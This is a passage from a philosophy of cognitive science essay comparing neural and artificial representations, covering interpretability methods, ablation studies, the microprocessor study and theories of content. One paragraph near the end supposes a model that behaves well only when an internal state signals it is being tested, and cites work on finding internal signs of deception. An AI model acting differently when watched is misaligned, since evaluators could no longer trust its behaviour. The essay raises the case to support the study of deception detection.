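Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*, think some imprecision in the concept is unavoidable at this stage. The concept, they say, is meant to help explain how nervous systems produce abilities such as perception and memory. Nobody yet knows whether the successful explanations will involve single neurons, whole networks or patterns that unfold over time, or which features of the environment they will include. It also isn't clear exactly what "working memory" or "decision-making" covers. A strict definition would rule out possibilities before anyone had investigated them.

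They illustrate the purpose of the concept with the spots of light people see when they press on their eyes. Retinal cells respond to pressure as well as to light, but scientists say the cells represent only light, because light is what vision is for. So in practice, scientists already use function to decide what something represents, even though function made little difference to their answers in the survey.

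A commenter on their post asked how scientists would recognise a successful explanation if nobody can say what one looks like. The objection is reasonable but overstated. Scientists don't need to know the form of an explanation to notice that it correctly predicts where a mouse will lick. The commenter also argued that meaning is the wrong kind of thing to find in a causal system, so more data can't help. This is a version of Ramsey's worry, and it would apply to any attempt to explain content in terms of causes and functions, not just to vague ones.

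Favela and Machery's *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”* mentions a third option, which is to tolerate the imprecision, as biologists do with "gene". Such concepts survive partly because people in different fields can share them.

For neural networks, though, this advantage is also a danger. *What are we talking about?*, by researchers who disagree about how to define representation, describes uses that range from a simple correlation between a response and a stimulus to a model of the world that works without current input. With such different meanings available, researchers can easily use the word in one sense for brains and another for networks without noticing. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's defence also covers only uses that serve the concept's explanatory purpose, so it does not support calling every activation vector a representation. And because experiments on networks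 are quick and cheap, interpretability researchers have less reason to leave the ambiguity unresolved for long.

### Where networks are easier to study

Interpretability researchers can record every activation in a network exactly and rerun the same input as often as they like. Neuroscientists usually record a small sample of an animal's brain cells, or use brain scans that pool the activity of many thousands of cells. If they find that a place cell tracks the animal's location, they can't check every other cell for one that tracks it better.

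Networks also allow better interventions. Robinson and colleagues could activate a few chosen cells, but nobody can copy the whole state of a rat's hippocampus at one moment and restore it at another, as researchers routinely do with networks. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, notes that researchers have read syntactic features out of language models and manipulated them with predictable effects on behaviour. If researchers worry that an altered network state is unnatural, they can often compare it with a natural one. Neuroscientists who activate cells with light have the same worry but fewer ways to check.

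A network's history is also easier to study than a brain's. Researchers can retrain the dog network with foxes at dusk in the training data and see what happens to the unit, but nobody can rerun the evolution of frogs in a world where many small moving things are not flies. Millière recommends controlling what networks learn from, much as biologists raise animals in controlled surroundings. It is more doubtful, however, whether a network's history can give its parts functions. Everyone agrees that natural selection shaped the rat's brain, while gradient descent is a disputed source of functions.

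The rat's evolutionary history also explains at most part of what its place cells represent. A place cell can start to respond to the corner of a new laboratory box within minutes, and no ancestor of the rat ever gained anything from representing that corner. Evolution may have given the hippocampus the function of mapping surroundings, but the rat's own experience links this cell to this corner. So if learning can't supply content, many of the brain's best-known representations are in doubt too.

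### Where brains have the stronger case

A rat walks through the places its cells respond to and may find food or a cat there, whereas a language model learns about places from what people have written. This is the clearest advantage brains have, but they don't have it over every network. A network that controls a robot and learns from the robot's collisions is much closer to the rat in this respect.

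Representations in brains also seem to explain a wider range of behaviour. Morris and colleagues (1982) found that rats with a damaged hippocampus struggled to find a platform hidden under murky water but could swim to one they could see. An internal map would explain this difference, and it fits the correlation with location, the replay of routes and the mice that licked in the wrong place. By contrast, Othello-GPT's board explains moves in one game, and in large language models, swapping one country for another often failed to change all the answers that should have changed together. Still, the evidence about the hippocampus comes from different animals in different laboratories over half a century, and no single rat has shown all of these effects.

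### Neither side has obvious units

Brain cells may not be more natural units than directions in activation space. Even place cells, which are unusually easy to interpret, depend on context. A cell that fires in the corner of one box may fire in the middle of another, or not at all. To interpret its firing, one has to know which box the rat is in and what the other cells are doing.

Neuroscientists who look for patterns across many cells have to choose how to describe those patterns, just as interpretability researchers do. Poldrack says there is no single correct space in which to compare patterns of activity. Even in MT, an area known to represent the direction and speed of motion, standard ways of simplifying the data don't always recover that structure.

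A further difficulty is that systems can do the same thing with different internal states. CCN's *Keynote & Tutorial*, from the 2026 programme of a conference on computational neuroscience, describes a tutorial that begins with the simplest case, a network with two layers and no activation functions:

y = W₂W₁x

If we multiply W₁ by any invertible matrix A and undo this in the next layer, the output is unchanged:

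(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂W₁x

Suppose one network copies two inputs into its hidden layer. Another doubles the first input and halves the second, and its output layer reverses the change. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first network's hidden states are perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0. The second network's are (2, ½) and (2, −½), with a similarity of about 0.88. The two networks give the same output for every input, but someone who compared their hidden states would think only the second represents these inputs as similar.

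This is a particular problem for the common practice of comparing network activity with brain activity. A mismatch doesn't show that the two compute different things. The tutorial's organisers think such comparisons can be meaningful under certain conditions, but say similar or different patterns of activity aren't enough by themselves.

### What a microprocessor can teach both fields

Nobody fully understands how a brain works, so it is hard to tell whether the methods of neuroscience give the right answers. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) therefore tried them on something people do understand, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They simulated the chip running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour and each transistor as a brain cell.

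Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time. For nearly half of the transistors, this made no difference, and for nearly half it stopped all three games. Disabling any of a smaller number stopped only one game, because each of these transistors carries out some small operation that the program for that game happened to need. A careless researcher might have wrongly concluded that some of them were specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although their function was not directly related to brightness.

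Like interpretability researchers, Jonas and Kording had complete recordings and could intervene wherever they liked. So access to a system's internal states is not enough to understand it.

The study casts the most doubt on experiments that remove something and check whether performance suffers. It casts less doubt on experiments that replace one value with another and predict a particular new result. For example, someone who suspected that part of the chip stored the player's remaining lives could change 3 to 5 and see whether the player got two more. The transistors that seemed to detect brightness would have failed a test like this. Most of the convincing results about networks, such as the edits to Othello-GPT's board, come from this kind of test, and so does the result in which mice licked in the wrong place.

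### Three options for a theory

If brains and networks differ in these ways, a theory of representation for brains might not fit networks. Dimitri Coelho Mollo describes three possibilities in *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), the abstract of a talk to the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. Existing theories might apply to networks unchanged, they might apply with modifications, or networks might need a substantially different theory.

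He doubts that existing theories apply unchanged, because most of these systems get information about the world only from human-made texts and photographs, and their training may not be the kind of selection that gives rise to functions.

The second option requires changes on both points. A revised theory would have to show that a network can represent the world using only information that reaches it through people. It would also have to allow other kinds of selection, and show that training selects states because of how the world is, rather than because of how people describe it. Coelho Mollo thinks that if this failed, the states of these systems would represent only how certain groups of people represent the world. Explanations of them would then differ fundamentally from those in cognitive science.

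The line between these two options depends on which theory one starts from. Shea's theory already counts learning as a source of functions, so it might need little or no change to cover a network that learns to steer a robot, but it would need more to cover a language model. The answer may differ between networks, and a given explanation depends only on the answer for the network it concerns.

The third option leads to a dilemma. If a new theory also relies on information and selection, it may amount to the second option. If it is really different, representations in networks may be so unlike those in brains that researchers lose their justification for using the methods of cognitive science to study them. Coelho Mollo still encourages philosophers to develop such theories, since nobody can judge them until they exist.

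### Do the methods depend on a theory of content?

The second half of the dilemma seems too strong for some of these methods. Coelho Mollo's examples include ablation, which means disabling part of a system to see what it can no longer do. Geneticists disable genes in mice, and mechanics unplug parts of engines, without supposing that the genes or engine parts represent anything. If removing a direction from a language model stops its verbs from agreeing with their subjects, we have learned something about the model whichever theory of content is true, and even if none is. Jonas and Kording's results show that ablation can mislead, but a better theory of content wouldn't fix this, because the mistake is in how people infer function from damage.

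Much the same is true of another of his examples, studying which stimuli a state responds to. Researchers can use an encoding model to show by arithmetic that a cell's firing depends on location and not on direction.

Researchers need a theory of content when they say that a response was a mistake, choose between two contents that always go together, or carry conclusions from brains to networks. Suppose psychologists find that people who misrepresent a city's location make a certain pattern of errors about distances. We can expect the same pattern from a language model only if its state represents the city in a similar way. A radically new theory of content would put such inferences at risk, but researchers could still use the experiments themselves.

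The first half of the dilemma isn't much of a problem either. If a theory made for networks turned out to be a modified version of an existing theory, it wouldn't be new, but it would be just as useful.

### What a theory made for networks might contain

One candidate falls between the two halves of the dilemma. Williams (2026), in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, keeps the idea that a state represents what it has the function of carrying information about, but doesn't derive the function from training. He argues that because networks are artefacts, their functions should depend partly on what people make and use them for. If someone deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, it has the function of answering them, which he calls a deployment function, even if its training only rewarded prediction.

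A part of the network gets its own function from what it contributes. If the chatbot answers questions about Poland partly because a certain state carries information about Warsaw, then carrying that information is the state's function. Williams argues that engineers can give a function to a part they know nothing about. His example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually long in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, so he concludes that forming the plates was the minerals' function.

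On this account, the dog unit has a definite content even if the network's training photographs included no foxes at dusk. When a biologist uses the network to count dogs, the unit makes the count more accurate by responding to dogs and less accurate by responding to a fox, so its response to the fox is an error. Williams also points out that interpretability researchers generally care more about how a model will perform in its current use than about how it came to be that way.

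The drawback is that a state's content can change when nothing inside the network changes. If one person uses a chatbot to check facts and another uses it to write fiction, the same state may be wrong for one and not for the other. Someone who agrees with Egan that content depends on our purposes won't mind this, but a realist probably will.

A more serious problem concerns states that serve nobody's purposes. Suppose a model behaves well only when an internal state indicates that someone is testing it. Researchers would want to say that this state represents being tested, but it contributes nothing to what the developers or users want. It therefore has no deployment function and, on Williams's account, seems to represent nothing. In another abstract for the same ESPP meeting, Tom-Felix Berger argues that skilled deception may look exactly like honesty from the outside, so researchers need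 to find its internal signs. A theory for networks should cover the states that matter most for detecting deception. Training history may explain these states better, since training could have reinforced the state in this example because it tracked tests. A good theory might therefore need to derive functions from both training and deployment.

The case for networks would also have to include an account of what form their representations take. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, in *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, warn against modelling internal representations on public ones such as sentences, pictures and maps. People use public representations to communicate, and these get their meaning from conventions and intentions, whereas internal representations guide processes that respond to them mechanically, without anyone interpreting them. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani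 think the comparison has misled researchers before. In the 1980s, critics of neural networks argued that thought must have a language-like format because people who can think one thought can recombine its parts into others. Later work suggested that networks could approximate this ability without explicit symbols and rules.

Millière gives an example of such a format. To understand "Ann thanked Bob", a system must keep track of who thanked whom. A traditional program might have one memory slot for the person who thanks and another for the person thanked, with either name able to go in either slot. Language models seem to have learned something similar, but they use regions of activation space that don't always work like separate slots. A role can be more or less independent of the name that fills it. Neither sentences nor maps work like this, so someone looking only for sentence-like or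 map-like representations would miss it.

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani propose defining formats by the computations a system can perform on its states. This should be easier for networks than for brains, because researchers know every operation a network carries out.

The same warning might apply to content. Interpretability researchers mostly describe what they find in ordinary words, and the Jacobian lens that Gurnee and colleagues used has directions only for single tokens. But a network could represent things people have no word for. *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics* explores this possibility and asks how we could recognise such contents. It also explores the idea that AI systems might need a fundamentally different account of what gives their states content.

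Othello-GPT is a modest example of how this might happen. Researchers missed its simple encoding of the board until they probed for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". They could find it because "mine" and "yours" are also familiar ideas, and because they could test the new description by predicting the network's moves. The same kind of test would work for a category that no human player had ever needed, but someone would first have to think of the category.
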